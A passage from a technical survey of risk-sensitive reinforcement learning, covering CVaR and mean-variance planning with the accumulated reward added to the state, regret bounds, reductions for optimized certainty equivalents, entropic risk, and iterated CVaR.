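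The method correctly picks b = 0.5 and the certain option. Between the two targets, the score dips to about 0.12 at b ≈ 0.59, so a search that started near 1 and only moved uphill would stop at the gamble. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a grid of b values instead. The score changes by at most the larger of 1 and 1/τ − 1 per unit of b, so a small τ needs a finer grid. They give this limit as 1, which holds only for τ of 0.5 or more.

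The stock at X is always 0, so the choice there depends only on the target. The stock matters in the earlier two-step example, where the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and the second offers a sure 0.4 or a risky action that gives 0 or 1. At τ = 0.75, the best target is b = 1.4. With a stock of 0, the expected shortfall is 1.0 for the sure reward and 0.9 for the risky action. With a stock of 1, it is 0 for the sure reward and 0.2 for the risky action. The learner should therefore take the risk only after a first reward of 0. This is the history-dependent policy described earlier, which scores 1.4 − 0.45/0.75 = 0.80.

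### How much the stock costs

A policy that uses only the step, the state and the stock can do as well as one that uses the whole history. Bastani and colleagues prove this for every score that averages quantiles, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an argument that covers any score of the return distribution. For any history-dependent policy, we can calculate how often it takes each action at each step and in each combination of state and stock, averaged over all the histories that lead there. A new policy that chooses at random with these frequencies has the same chance as the original of being in each combination at the next step, and so on until the end. The final stock is the return, so both policies have the same return distribution.

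Adding the stock (the total reward so far) to the state enlarges the state space. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, an episode of H steps has at most 2KH + 1 possible stocks. For arbitrary rewards, the number of possible stocks can double at every step, reaching about a million after 20 steps.

Bastani and colleagues limit the number of stock values by rounding each reward up to a multiple of some small η. Over H steps, this changes the return by less than Hη, so the resulting policy scores at most Hη below the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 20 steps, getting within 0.01 of the best score requires η = 0.0005 and about 40,000 stock values per state. A large MDP with that many values is slow to solve, but the number of values is still far smaller than the number of policies.

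### Which scores can planning with the stock optimise?

Even when the state holds enough information, backward planning may not use it correctly. Ávila Pires and colleagues work out when it does. Their method, distributional dynamic programming, keeps a return distribution for every combination of state and stock, and applies v to the stock plus the future return. Because v is applied to this total, the translation property is no longer needed, but independence still is. In undiscounted MDPs with a finite horizon, independence is both necessary and sufficient.

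The method can therefore optimise every expected utility in such MDPs, including the square root above. The initial stock can also encode a target. For example, starting at −3 and minimising the expected distance of the final stock from zero gives a policy for collecting exactly 3. One policy can serve many targets this way. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that could reach a range of specified scores in the video game Pong.

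When rewards are discounted and the process has no fixed end, the guarantee also requires that rescaling not change the ranking and that v be Lipschitz, meaning that v changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution.

| Objective | Undiscounted, finite horizon | Discounted, no fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall below a target | Yes | Yes |
| Expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes |
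| Expected squared distance from a target | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Can fail |
| CVaR, through a search over b | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR, applied directly at each step | No | No |

The failure in the fourth row is endless delay. Suppose the learner can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait for one step without reward, and the objective is the probability that the discounted return is above zero. Waiting once and then taking the reward is as good as taking it now. The same is true at the next step, so the planner may choose to wait every time, and the learner never gets the reward. The expected shortfall doesn't have this problem, because a later reward is worth less, so each delay makes the result worse.

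The two rows for CVaR are consistent because they describe different objectives. In the search over b, the planner minimises an expected shortfall, which satisfies independence. A planner that applied CVaR itself to the stock plus the future return would still choose the gamble at X, because the stock there is 0 and adds no information.

Other scores fail in the same way, and there is no obvious search that fixes the problem. An example from Ávila Pires and colleagues is the distance between the return distribution and a desired distribution. Suppose the desired distribution is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. A certain 0 and a certain 1 are equally far from it. But if half of all episodes end with 0, a certain 1 in the other half produces exactly the desired distribution, while a certain 0 does not.

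The method can also optimise some scores that are not expected utilities. For example, in undiscounted MDPs with a finite horizon, it can optimise a score that is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise.

### Mean-variance planning is hard even with the stock

Mean-variance is the first example of a safety value function that Aboutalebi and colleagues give, and it is one of the easiest scores to estimate in a bandit. In a known MDP, we can compute the mean and mean square of a policy's return by working backwards, then compute the variance from them. This makes it easy to evaluate a given policy, but finding the best policy is harder.

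Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that mean-variance can reward odd behaviour. A learner that has had unexpectedly large rewards early on may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the second step the learner chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean return of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing 1 only after a first reward of 0 gives a return of exactly 1 every time. With the score μ − ρσ² and ρ = 4, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. The benchmark therefore gives up a reward of 1 in half of all episodes, and a learner that always takes that reward has a regret of 0.5 per episode.

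Adding the stock helps here as it did for CVaR. The variance is the smallest value, over all m, of E[(Z − m)²], so

μ − ρσ² = max over m of E[ Z − ρ(Z − m)² ].

For a fixed m this is an expected utility, and planning with the stock can optimise it. In the example, m = 1 gives the policy with a guaranteed return of 1. The remaining difficulty is the number of stock values.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always decide this in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

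The proof turns a known hard problem into an MDP. The problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. In the MDP, the episode ends immediately with a return of 0 with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the learner passes through one state for each number and either adds that number to its return or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if the return is also 0 in this second case, which requires an equal split. The list 3, 1, 2 has one, because 3 = 1 + 2. For a hundred numbers with thirty digits each, no fast general method is known.

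A small change extends the argument to the score μ − ρσ². We double all the numbers and add a guaranteed reward of 1 to the second case, so that the total S there is always odd. At ρ = 1 the score is S/2 − S²/4, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at S = 1, and this is possible only if an equal split exists.

The hardness proof needs rewards with many digits. When rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, Mannor and Tsitsiklis can approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance in time polynomial in the size of the numbers. Rounding extends this to other rewards. The hardness result is therefore not a serious obstacle for a problem with coarse rewards, such as a count of successful treatments. Even so, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the problem as having no efficient solution method.

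Restricting the learner to policies that ignore the stock makes planning harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the problem then stays NP-hard even if all the numbers are small. Such a policy must act the same way in a given state whatever has happened before, so the planner can no longer choose separately for each history, and a choice that suits one history may be wrong for another.

This computational hardness does not rule out sublinear regret in principle, because regret measures only what the learner loses in the episodes it plays, not its computing time. But the learner has to plan repeatedly as its estimates change, so a slow planner can make a good regret bound useless in practice.

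### Two attempts to avoid the stock

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed planning for CVaR by adding the current tail level to the state instead of the stock. The tail level always lies between 0 and 1, while the stock can be any number, so this should take less computation. In the state-X example, the level falls from 0.4 at the start to 0.25 at X, and planning with 0.25 gives the right answer. Many later papers built on this method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method evaluates a fixed policy correctly but can fail to find the best one, however finely it divides the tail levels.

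This happens in a small example with τ = 0.5. The episode leads to state Y or state W with equal probability. Y gives a reward of 0.7, and at W the learner chooses between a certain reward of 0.4 and a coin toss between 0 and 1. Over the whole episode, the certain option gives a CVaR of 0.4 and the toss gives 0.35.

The method treats CVaR as a game against an opponent who decides how much of the worst half of outcomes comes from each state. The opponent's best move is to take all of it from W against the certain option, and equal amounts from both states against the toss. A real policy must be fixed before the opponent moves, but the method lets the learner choose after seeing the opponent's move, which gives a value of 0.45, more than any policy achieves. The method also passes a tail level of about 0.83 to W. The two options tie at that level, so the method may well return the toss.

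Godbout and Durand prove that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and the tail level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend planning separately for each level of interest, as the search over b does.

The other attempt uses the one family of risk measures that has a Bellman equation. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) compute the optimal policies for all values of λ in a chosen range. There are finitely many, since each is optimal over one or more whole intervals of λ. They then evaluate the measure of interest, such as CVaR, for each policy and keep the best. In the state-X example, the gamble is optimal for λ above −3.47 and the certain option for λ below it. Their CVaRs are 0.20 and 0.25, so the method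 correctly chooses the certain option.

It can't always do so, because every policy on the list is Markov and ignores the stock. In the two-step example at τ = 0.75, it could reach at most 0.73, compared with 0.80 for a policy that uses the stock.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues tested the method on a shop that decides how much to order in each of ten periods. The list contained 20 policies. At τ = 0.05, the best of them had a CVaR of 32.5, against 31.5 for the policy with the highest mean. The chance that total profit would be at most a quarter of the best achievable mean was 11 in 100,000 for the policy with the highest mean, 1.3 in 100,000 for the best policy on the list, and 0.06 in 100,000 for the best policy that used the stock. Choosing from the list removed most of this risk but left it at about 20 times the minimum.

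## How much regret does learning cost when risk is measured over a whole episode?

If the MDP is known, a planner can find the policy with the best CVaR once the state includes the stock. A learner must first estimate the transition probabilities, and each episode it plays with a worse policy adds to the regret. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret for CVaR at tail level τ is of order √(AK/τ) after K pulls in a bandit with A arms, and √(SAK/τ) after K episodes in an MDP with S states and A actions. For the mean, the rates are √(AK) and √(SAK). Replacing the mean with CVaR therefore multiplies the regret by 1/√τ in both models, and moving from a bandit to an MDP with S states multiplies it by √S at any tail level.

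### Why a small tail slows learning

Wang and colleagues prove the bandit lower bound with arms that pay 1 or 0. An arm that pays 1 with probability 1 − τ has a CVaR of 0, because the worst fraction τ of its outcomes are all zeros. Raising the probability of a 1 by ε turns a share ε/τ of those zeros into ones, so the CVaR rises to ε/τ. But the divergence between the two arms, which measures how easily a learner can tell them apart from samples, is only of order ε²/τ.

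At τ = 0.05, for example, arms with success probabilities 0.95 and 0.955 differ by 0.1 in CVaR. Their divergence is about 0.00028, so distinguishing them takes thousands of pulls. Arms with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 also differ by 0.1, but in their means, and their divergence is about 70 times larger.

The proof turns this into regret by comparing two bandits:

1. In the first bandit, arm 1 pays 1 with probability 1 − τ + ε, and every other arm does so with probability 1 − τ.
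2. Among the other arms, pick the one that the learner pulls least often in this bandit. It gets at most K/(A − 1) pulls on average.
3. The second bandit is the same, except that the chosen arm now pays 1 with probability 1 − τ + 2ε and is therefore the best.
4. Set ε² = (A − 1)τ/(8K). So few pulls of the chosen arm can't reliably reveal which bandit the learner is in.

The learner must therefore have a substantial chance of pulling the wrong arm about half the time in at least one of the two bandits. Each such pull adds at least ε/τ to the regret, and K · ε/τ is of order √(AK/τ). The exact bound is √((A − 1)K/τ)/(24e), where 24e is about 65. Wang and colleagues state it for K of at least √((A − 1)/(8τ)), but the proof works only if ε is smaller than τ, which requires a larger K, of order A/τ.

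Only about τK of K outcomes fall in the worst fraction τ, and the average regret per pull, √(A/(τK)), is what an ordinary learner would have after τK pulls. At τ = 0.05, the risk-averse learner needs twenty times as many pulls as the ordinary one to reach the same average regret.

The Bernstein-UCB algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for any rewards between 0 and 1. It averages each arm's shortfalls below a target b, subtracts a bonus for uncertainty, and puts the result into the max form of CVaR. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. The algorithm matches the bound because its bonus accounts for the small variance of the shortfalls. At the best b, which is the τ-quantile, the shortfall is positive with probability at most τ, so its variance is at most τ and the error after n pulls is about √(τ/n). Dividing by τ gives an error in CVaR of 1/√(τn). If the bonus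 didn't account for the small variance, this error would be 1/(τ√n), and the regret bound would grow to √(AK)/τ. The confidence bound also covers the bias of the CVaR estimate, so Bernstein-UCB doesn't need the unbiased estimator that BESA+ assumes.

### Why the hardest MDPs are very large bandits

Wang and colleagues derive the MDP lower bound by applying the bandit bound to the MDPs described earlier. The states of these MDPs form a tree with rewards only at the last step, so each of the A^H action sequences is a separate arm. The tree has S = 1 + A + … + A^(H−1) states, so (A − 1)S = A^H − 1, and the bandit bound becomes √((A − 1)SK/τ)/65.

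With four actions and three steps, the tree has 21 states and 64 arms. It has 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, deterministic Markov policies, but a policy's choices matter only along the path it takes, and there are only 64 paths. This is why the regret grows with the square root of SA rather than with the number of policies. Episode length does not appear in the rate because returns stay between 0 and 1 however many steps there are.

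### CVaR-UCBVI, step by step

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, which adapts a standard method for the mean return, UCBVI. It assumes that the learner knows the reward distributions and that the transition probabilities are unknown but the same at every step. The stock is the remaining budget: a target b minus the rewards so far. Each episode goes as follows:

1. **Estimate.** For each action in each state, compute how often it has led to each next state, pooling the data from all earlier episodes and steps.
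2. **Plan.** Work backwards from the last step, and compute the smallest expected shortfall for every state and every remaining budget. At each step, subtract a bonus that shrinks as data on the action accumulate, and replace negative results by zero.
3. **Choose a budget.** Pick the initial budget b that maximises b − V(b)/τ, where V(b) is the estimated shortfall from the start state.
4. **Act.** In each state, take the action with the smallest estimated shortfall for the remaining budget. Then subtract the reward from the budget.
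5. **Update.** Add the observed transitions to the counts.

With high probability, the bonus keeps the estimated shortfall at or below the true minimum, so the score in step 3 is at least the best CVaR any policy can achieve. If the chosen policy does worse than this score, the difference comes from actions whose bonuses are still large, and taking those actions shrinks their bonuses. Tracking the budget requires no extra exploration, because the learner knows exactly how it changes.

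Wang and colleagues describe this as safe exploration, although low regret does not make every episode safe.

In practice the algorithm rounds rewards up to multiples of a small η, as Bastani and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/√K, which gives a running time of order S²AHK² over K episodes. The rounding loss can then be as large as KHη = H√K, which grows with K as fast as the main term of the regret, although they treat it as negligible. Setting η = 1/K limits the total loss to at most H but makes the computation take K times longer.

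### How the upper bounds came down

Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for CVaR in MDPs, as a special case of a result for weighted averages of quantiles. The result requires G(q), the total weight on the lowest fraction q of outcomes, to be Lipschitz with some constant L, so no quantile gets more than L times its weight in the mean. L is 1 for the mean and 1/τ for CVaR at level τ. A single quantile doesn't qualify, because all its weight is at one point.

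The proof rewrites the score of a return between 0 and H as

H − ∫ G(F(x)) dx,

where F(x) is the probability of a return of at most x and the integral runs from 0 to H. If the estimate of F is off by at most ε everywhere, the score is off by at most H · L · ε. One argument about errors in the estimated MDP thus covers every score in the class. For returns between 0 and 1, the regret is of order L · √(S³AHK), up to logarithmic factors.

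Bastani and colleagues tested their algorithm in a small grid world with slippery ice and four paths to a reward. One path gave a reward of 6 with probability 0.729, another gave 4 with probability 0.81, and falling gave nothing. The first path has the higher mean, but at τ = 0.33 its CVaR is 1.07, compared with 1.70 for the second. The algorithm converged to the best path within 40 episodes. UCBVI did not, but it maximises the mean, so this result doesn't show how fast it learns. A version of the algorithm without optimism also failed to converge, which is more informative because it had the same CVaR objective.

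CVaR-UCBVI improved the rate in three stages. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that grow more slowly than √K, and uses S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and τ = 0.05 as an example.

| Algorithm and assumption | Order of regret | In the example | Episodes until the average regret is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm of Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/τ | 4,000 · √K | 1.6 billion |
| CVaR-UCBVI, simple bonus | √(SAHK)/τ | 400 · √K | 16 million |
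| CVaR-UCBVI, variance-based bonus | √(SAK)/τ | 126 · √K | 1.6 million |
| The same, if returns are continuous | √(SAK/τ) | 28 · √K | 80,000 |

The simple bonus allows for the largest possible error at every step. The variance-based bonus relies on the variances at the H steps adding up to the variance of the whole episode's shortfall. This variance is at most 1, so the factor √H disappears. If it were at most τ, the regret would fall by another factor of √τ and match the lower bound.

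At the τ-quantile, the variance is at most τ, as in the bandit. But the learner picks its budget from estimates, so it may miss the quantile by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the return of every policy is continuous, with a density that never falls below some positive number. A budget with nearly the best score must then lie near the quantile. Without such an assumption, finding the quantile can be impossible. For example, the median of a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 is 0 by the usual convention, but the sample median is 1 about half the time, however large the sample.

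This assumption excludes every MDP in which returns take only finitely many values, including the trees used to prove the lower bound. The matching upper and lower bounds therefore applied to different problems, and Wang and colleagues left open whether the assumption was necessary.

### Removing the continuity assumption

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, August 2026) proved that the regret bound does not require a continuity assumption. The algorithm is unchanged, and the proof bounds the variance without using the quantile's location.

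Let b be the budget that the learner chooses, V(b) its optimistic estimate of the shortfall, and Y the actual shortfall in the episode.

1. Rewards are never negative, so a budget of 0 has no shortfall and scores exactly 0 in step 3 of the algorithm.
2. The learner chose b because it scores at least as high as every other budget, including 0. Hence b − V(b)/τ ≥ 0, which gives V(b) ≤ τb ≤ τ.
3. The true expected shortfall exceeds the estimate V(b) by some estimation error W, so E[Y] ≤ τ + W.
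4. Y lies between 0 and 1, so Y² ≤ Y. The variance of Y is at most E[Y²], hence at most E[Y], and therefore at most τ + W.

Over K episodes, the variances add up to at most Kτ plus the sum of the estimation errors. For large K, the errors sum to only order √(SAHK), so Kτ dominates the total. The regret is roughly √(SA × total)/τ, which is then about √(SAK/τ).

Suppose a return is 0 with probability τ and 1 otherwise. Every budget b between 0 and 1 then gives the same score. Chen's argument works for all of these budgets, whereas an argument that relies on finding one particular budget fails. Even at b = 1, the variance of the shortfall is τ(1 − τ).

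### How many episodes the bound needs

Chen's full bound has two further terms, of order SAH · K^(1/4)/τ and S²AH/τ. Both grow more slowly than √K, but the main term exceeds them only when K is at least of order S²A²H⁴/τ² and S³AH²/τ, respectively. In the table's example, these thresholds are 6.4 billion and 8 million episodes.

Those figures ignore constants and logarithms, so the 80,000 episodes in the last row of the table show how the bound scales, not how many episodes are guaranteed to be enough. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, the main term of the bound dominates only after about 10²¹ episodes. Regret over K episodes can never exceed K when returns lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing better until K reaches about eight trillion. Proofs of this kind use larger constants than necessary, so the algorithm may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

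The theorem also assumes that the reward distributions are known, which in an ordinary bandit would leave nothing to learn. The lower bound still applies because a tree's unknown probabilities can be placed in its transitions, with the last action leading to one of two extra states whose rewards are always 1 and 0, respectively. In an application, however, the reward distributions may well be unknown. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues estimates them too, so its weaker bound covers problems that Chen's doesn't.

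### Reducing other scores to ordinary reinforcement learning

CVaR is one of a family of scores known as optimized certainty equivalents. Each has the form

max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a utility function. One interpretation is that a person who will receive an uncertain amount X takes b of it now, and values what is left with u. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) requires u to be concave and never decreasing, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. CVaR, mean-variance and entropic risk with negative λ all have this form, although the quadratic utility behind mean-variance starts to fall once t exceeds 1/(2ρ). This is the same defect that made mean-variance rank arm A above arm C.

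Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, show how to turn an algorithm for the mean return into one for any score in this family. The state again includes the remaining budget. The modified MDP pays nothing until the end of the episode, and then pays u of the return minus the initial budget. In each episode:

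1. The ordinary algorithm supplies an optimistic value V(b) for every initial budget b.
2. The learner picks the budget that maximises b + V(b).
3. The ordinary algorithm plays the episode from that budget and learns from the result.

To prove this, let b be the chosen budget and V′(b) the true value of the policy that the algorithm plays from it. Because V is optimistic and b maximises b + V(b), the best achievable score is at most b + V(b). The policy's score is at least b + V′(b), because the score is a maximum over all budgets. The regret in the episode is therefore at most V(b) − V′(b), which a regret bound for the ordinary algorithm already controls.

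The total regret is then at most the ordinary algorithm's regret multiplied by the largest absolute value of u between −1 and 1:

| Score | u(t) | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR | min(t/τ, 0) | 1/τ | 20 at τ = 0.05 |
| Mean-variance | t − ρt² | 1 + ρ | 6 at ρ = 5 |
| Entropic risk, λ < 0 | (exp(λt) − 1)/λ | (exp(−λ) − 1)/(−λ) | 13.4 at λ = −4 |

This is the most modular of the results for whole-episode risk, because any improvement to ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms with optimistic values carries over. With UCBVI as the ordinary algorithm, the regret is the factor in the table times √(SAHK). Wang, Liang and colleagues also plug in an algorithm for MDPs with very many states whose transitions depend on a few hidden factors, and another for observations, such as images, in which only a small hidden part responds to the learner's actions. In the latter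 case, the regret depends on the size of that part and on the number of possible returns, which must be finite. This last algorithm is computationally inefficient even when the objective is the mean return.

A general reduction can give a looser regret bound than necessary for a particular score. For CVaR, it gives a factor of 1/τ where 1/√τ is possible. To get the better factor, the ordinary algorithm needs a regret bound that shrinks with the variance. The original proof also assumed continuous returns. Chen removes this assumption here too, using the same comparison with a budget of 0, but only for CVaR.

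The experiments used a variant of the earlier two-step example, in which the second step offers a choice between a guaranteed 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75. At τ = 0.25, the best policy gambles only after a first reward of 0 and has a CVaR of 0.75, while policies that ignore the first reward reach at most 0.5. The reduction with UCBVI averaged 0.75 over ten runs. When the objective was the mean minus twice the variance, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.5 for the best policy that ignores the first reward.

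Wang, Liang and colleagues also tested a second version of the reduction, which improves a policy by small gradient steps instead of exploring optimistically. With neural networks, it stalled for a while at a policy that ignored the first reward, then found the best policy after about 8,000 steps. This suggests that gradient methods can easily get stuck at policies that ignore the stock. The experiment shows that the method finds the right kind of policy, but the MDP is too small to show how regret grows with the number of states.

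*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) takes the same family of scores to discounted MDPs.

### Entropic risk is easy to plan for and expensive to learn

Entropic risk has its own Bellman equation, so a learner does not need the stock. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for entropic risk. Its algorithms average exp(λ · future return) over past visits, adjust the average by a bonus, and take the logarithm. When λ is negative, they subtract the bonus, because a smaller exponential means a higher return.

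Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so returns can reach H. The regret bounds of 2020 grow exponentially in |λ|H². The square comes from the proof, which lets the estimation error grow by a factor of up to exp(|λ|H) at each of the H steps. In *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) tracked the error in exp(λ · value) instead of the error in the value itself. For positive λ, a step with reward r then multiplies the error by exp(λr), which is at most exp(λ), and negative λ works similarly. Over H steps, the error grows by a factor of at most exp(|λ|H). They also made the bonus shrink towards the end of the episode, where fewer rewards remain and the possible error is smaller.

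Write x for |λ|H. Up to logarithmic factors, the better of the two bounds from 2021 is

((eˣ − 1)/x) · √(H³SAK).

This is the ordinary regret multiplied by an exponential factor, which tends to 1 as λ goes to 0. The reduction above gives the same factor once returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fei and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth, although their lower bound has x/2 in the exponent:

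| x | Factor in the lower bound | Factor in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 29 |
| 10 | 15 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 1,100 | 24 million |

Entropic risk always lies between 0 and H, so its units don't explain the growth. Even a learner that learns nothing has a regret of at most KH over K episodes. With x = 10, S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, the upper bound falls below KH only after about two billion episodes, even without its logarithms and constants. Liang and Luo (2022) also prove upper and lower bounds for entropic risk in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*.

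Rare failures explain why the exponential is unavoidable. Take H = 10 and λ = −1. A policy that always returns 10 has an entropic risk of 10. Another policy returns 0 with probability exp(−10), about once in 22,000 episodes, and otherwise returns 10. Its entropic risk is 9.31, so each episode played with it adds 0.69 to the regret. The learner typically needs about 22,000 episodes with this second policy to see a failure, and until then its returns are identical to those of the first.

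Regret for CVaR is similarly large when its tail is equally small. At τ = exp(−|λ|H), the factor 1/√τ is exp(|λ|H/2), the same exponential as in the lower bound for entropic risk. Learning is slow because the outcomes that determine the score are rare, whether or not the score has a convenient Bellman equation. At τ = 0.05, the tail is one episode in twenty, and the factor is only about 4.5.

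## What changes when risk is measured afresh at every step?

Optimising the CVaR of a whole episode requires tracking the stock, because the best action in a state depends on earlier rewards and on what might have happened instead. Dynamic risk removes this dependence by changing the objective. It works back from the last step to the first, and at each step it applies a risk measure to the value of the next state.

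Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use CVaR for this and call the result iterated CVaR. The value of a policy π is

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR( Vₕ₊₁(s′) ), with Vₕ(s) = Qₕ(s, πₕ(s)),

where s′ is the random next state and V is zero after the last step. This is the Bellman equation with one change: instead of averaging over all next states, it averages over the worst fraction τ of them. The regret after K episodes is

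R(K) = Σₖ ( V⋆ − V(πₖ) ),

where V(πₖ) is the value of the learner's policy at the start of episode k and V⋆ is the highest value that any policy can reach. If an episode has only one random outcome, this is again the safety-aware regret of a bandit, with CVaR as the score.

### Planning backwards without the stock

Backward planning works here because raising the value of a next state never lowers the CVaR one step earlier. The planner can therefore choose the best action in each state without knowing how the learner got there, so some Markov policy is optimal. In the state-X example, the gamble is now better than the certain option both at X and at the start of the episode, where their values are 0.3125 and 0.25. A learner that recomputes its plan at X thus has no reason to change it.

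This agreement between earlier and later judgements is called time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) defines it for two plans with the same immediate payoff. If the first plan is at least as good from the next step on, whatever happens, then it must be at least as good now. Under mild conditions, only recursive measures have this property. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) shows that every time-consistent measure is a chain of one-step measures, provided that a sure extra payment always improves the score by the amount of the payment. The designer can still choose the one-step measures, which can differ from step to step.

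When the one-step measure is CVaR, a policy can be optimal from the start and still make a worse choice later. Suppose τ = 0.1, and half of all episodes lead to a state with a reward of 0. The other half lead to a state where the learner chooses between rewards of 0.5 and 1. The value at the start is 0 whichever it chooses, so a learner that always takes 0.5 has no regret. Moghimi and Ku (2025) explain in *Beyond CVaR* that CVaR doesn't guarantee that *every* optimal policy is time-consistent, because it ignores improvements outside the tail. Giving the mean some weight in the one-step measure fixes this. Whole-episode CVaR also ignores improvements outside the tail.

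### The score depends on when outcomes arrive

Suppose an episode consists of 100 fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 1, and τ = 0.5. Iterated CVaR is calculated backward from the last flip. The worst half of each flip's outcomes is 0, so every flip adds 0 and the iterated CVaR of the episode is 0. CVaR applied once to the total is about 46.

The chance that all 100 flips come up 0 is about one in 10³⁰. Under iterated CVaR, the flips are still worth no more than a guaranteed total of 0. If the learner could take a sure reward of 1 instead, each episode in which it chose the flips would add 1 to its regret.

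The difference between whole-episode and iterated CVaR grows with the number of flips. Good and bad luck partly cancel over an episode, so whole-episode CVaR falls below the mean by an amount that grows only as the square root of the number of flips. With iterated CVaR, good luck at one step can't offset bad luck at another. For 10,000 flips, whole-episode CVaR is about 40 below the mean, while iterated CVaR is 5,000 below it.

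The way the episode divides into steps also matters. If the learner sees the results of the same 100 flips in batches, iterated CVaR treats each batch as one step:

| How the results arrive | Iterated CVaR, τ = 0.5 | Entropic risk, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 batches of 50 | 44.4 | 38.0 |
| 10 batches of 10 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| 50 batches of 2 | 25.0 | 38.0 |
| One at a time | 0 | 38.0 |

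The total reward has the same distribution in every row, but iterated CVaR varies. It therefore depends on more than that distribution, whereas a safety value function applied to the return would depend only on it. A designer who asks for the average of the worst half of outcomes and uses iterated CVaR gets a number that is not the CVaR of the total reward or of any other quantity the designer named.

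Entropic risk is the same in every row because applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it once. It is essentially the only measure with this property. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) prove in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that a dynamic risk measure must be entropic if it is law-invariant (only the distribution of the outcome counts), time-consistent, and "relevant" (any possible loss makes the score worse). The mean and the worst case are the limits of the entropic family.

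They also prove a version that doesn't require the score to rise by the same amount when a fixed amount is added to the return. The possible scores are then the guaranteed returns that are as good as the gamble under some expected utility. Restoring the requirement leaves only the mean and entropic risk, as in the theorem of Marthe and colleagues. A designer who wants both consistent choices and a score of the total return can therefore choose only the number λ.

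### Is it always more cautious?

The coin-flip example suggests that dynamic risk is more cautious, and *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* says that it tends to lead to more conservative actions. The state-X example is an exception. There, a learner using iterated CVaR takes the gamble even though its whole-episode CVaR is only 0.20, and ends up with nothing in 32% of episodes instead of 20%.

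Both results make sense if we think of CVaR as a game against an opponent who changes the probabilities of outcomes. CVaR at level τ is the lowest mean the opponent can cause if no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/τ. This limit applies to the probabilities of complete episodes in whole-episode CVaR, and to those of each transition separately in iterated CVaR.

Over many steps, an opponent with a separate limit for each transition can do far more damage than one that changes the probabilities of whole episodes. It can make every coin flip come up 0. But at state X it can raise the gamble's chance of failure only from 0.15 to 0.375, while the other opponent can raise it to 0.6.

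Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) use this connection in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* to treat iterated CVaR as a robust planning problem. Its value can therefore be interpreted as the mean return in the worst MDP whose transition probabilities are at most 1/τ times the assumed ones. This is a reason to use iterated CVaR if the designer distrusts the transition probabilities in each state separately.

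Du and colleagues argue from a medical example that iterated CVaR does more to avoid catastrophes. Restated with a reward of 0 for death and 1 for a full cure, it compares two treatments at τ = 0.05, each with two random steps:

- The first kills 0.25% of patients, leaves 9.5% partly recovered with a reward of 0.6, and cures the rest.
- The second kills 0.01%, leaves about 2% partly recovered with a reward of 0.5, and cures the rest.

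Iterated CVaR is 0 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. Du and colleagues calculate that whole-episode CVaR is 0.57 for the first and 0.499 for the second, which would make the first treatment better. But the 0.499 is wrong, because it is calculated as if nearly all of the worst 5% of patients under the second treatment partly recover. Only about 2% of patients end that way, and the rest of the worst 5% are cured. The correct figure is 0.8, so the second treatment is better by both measures.

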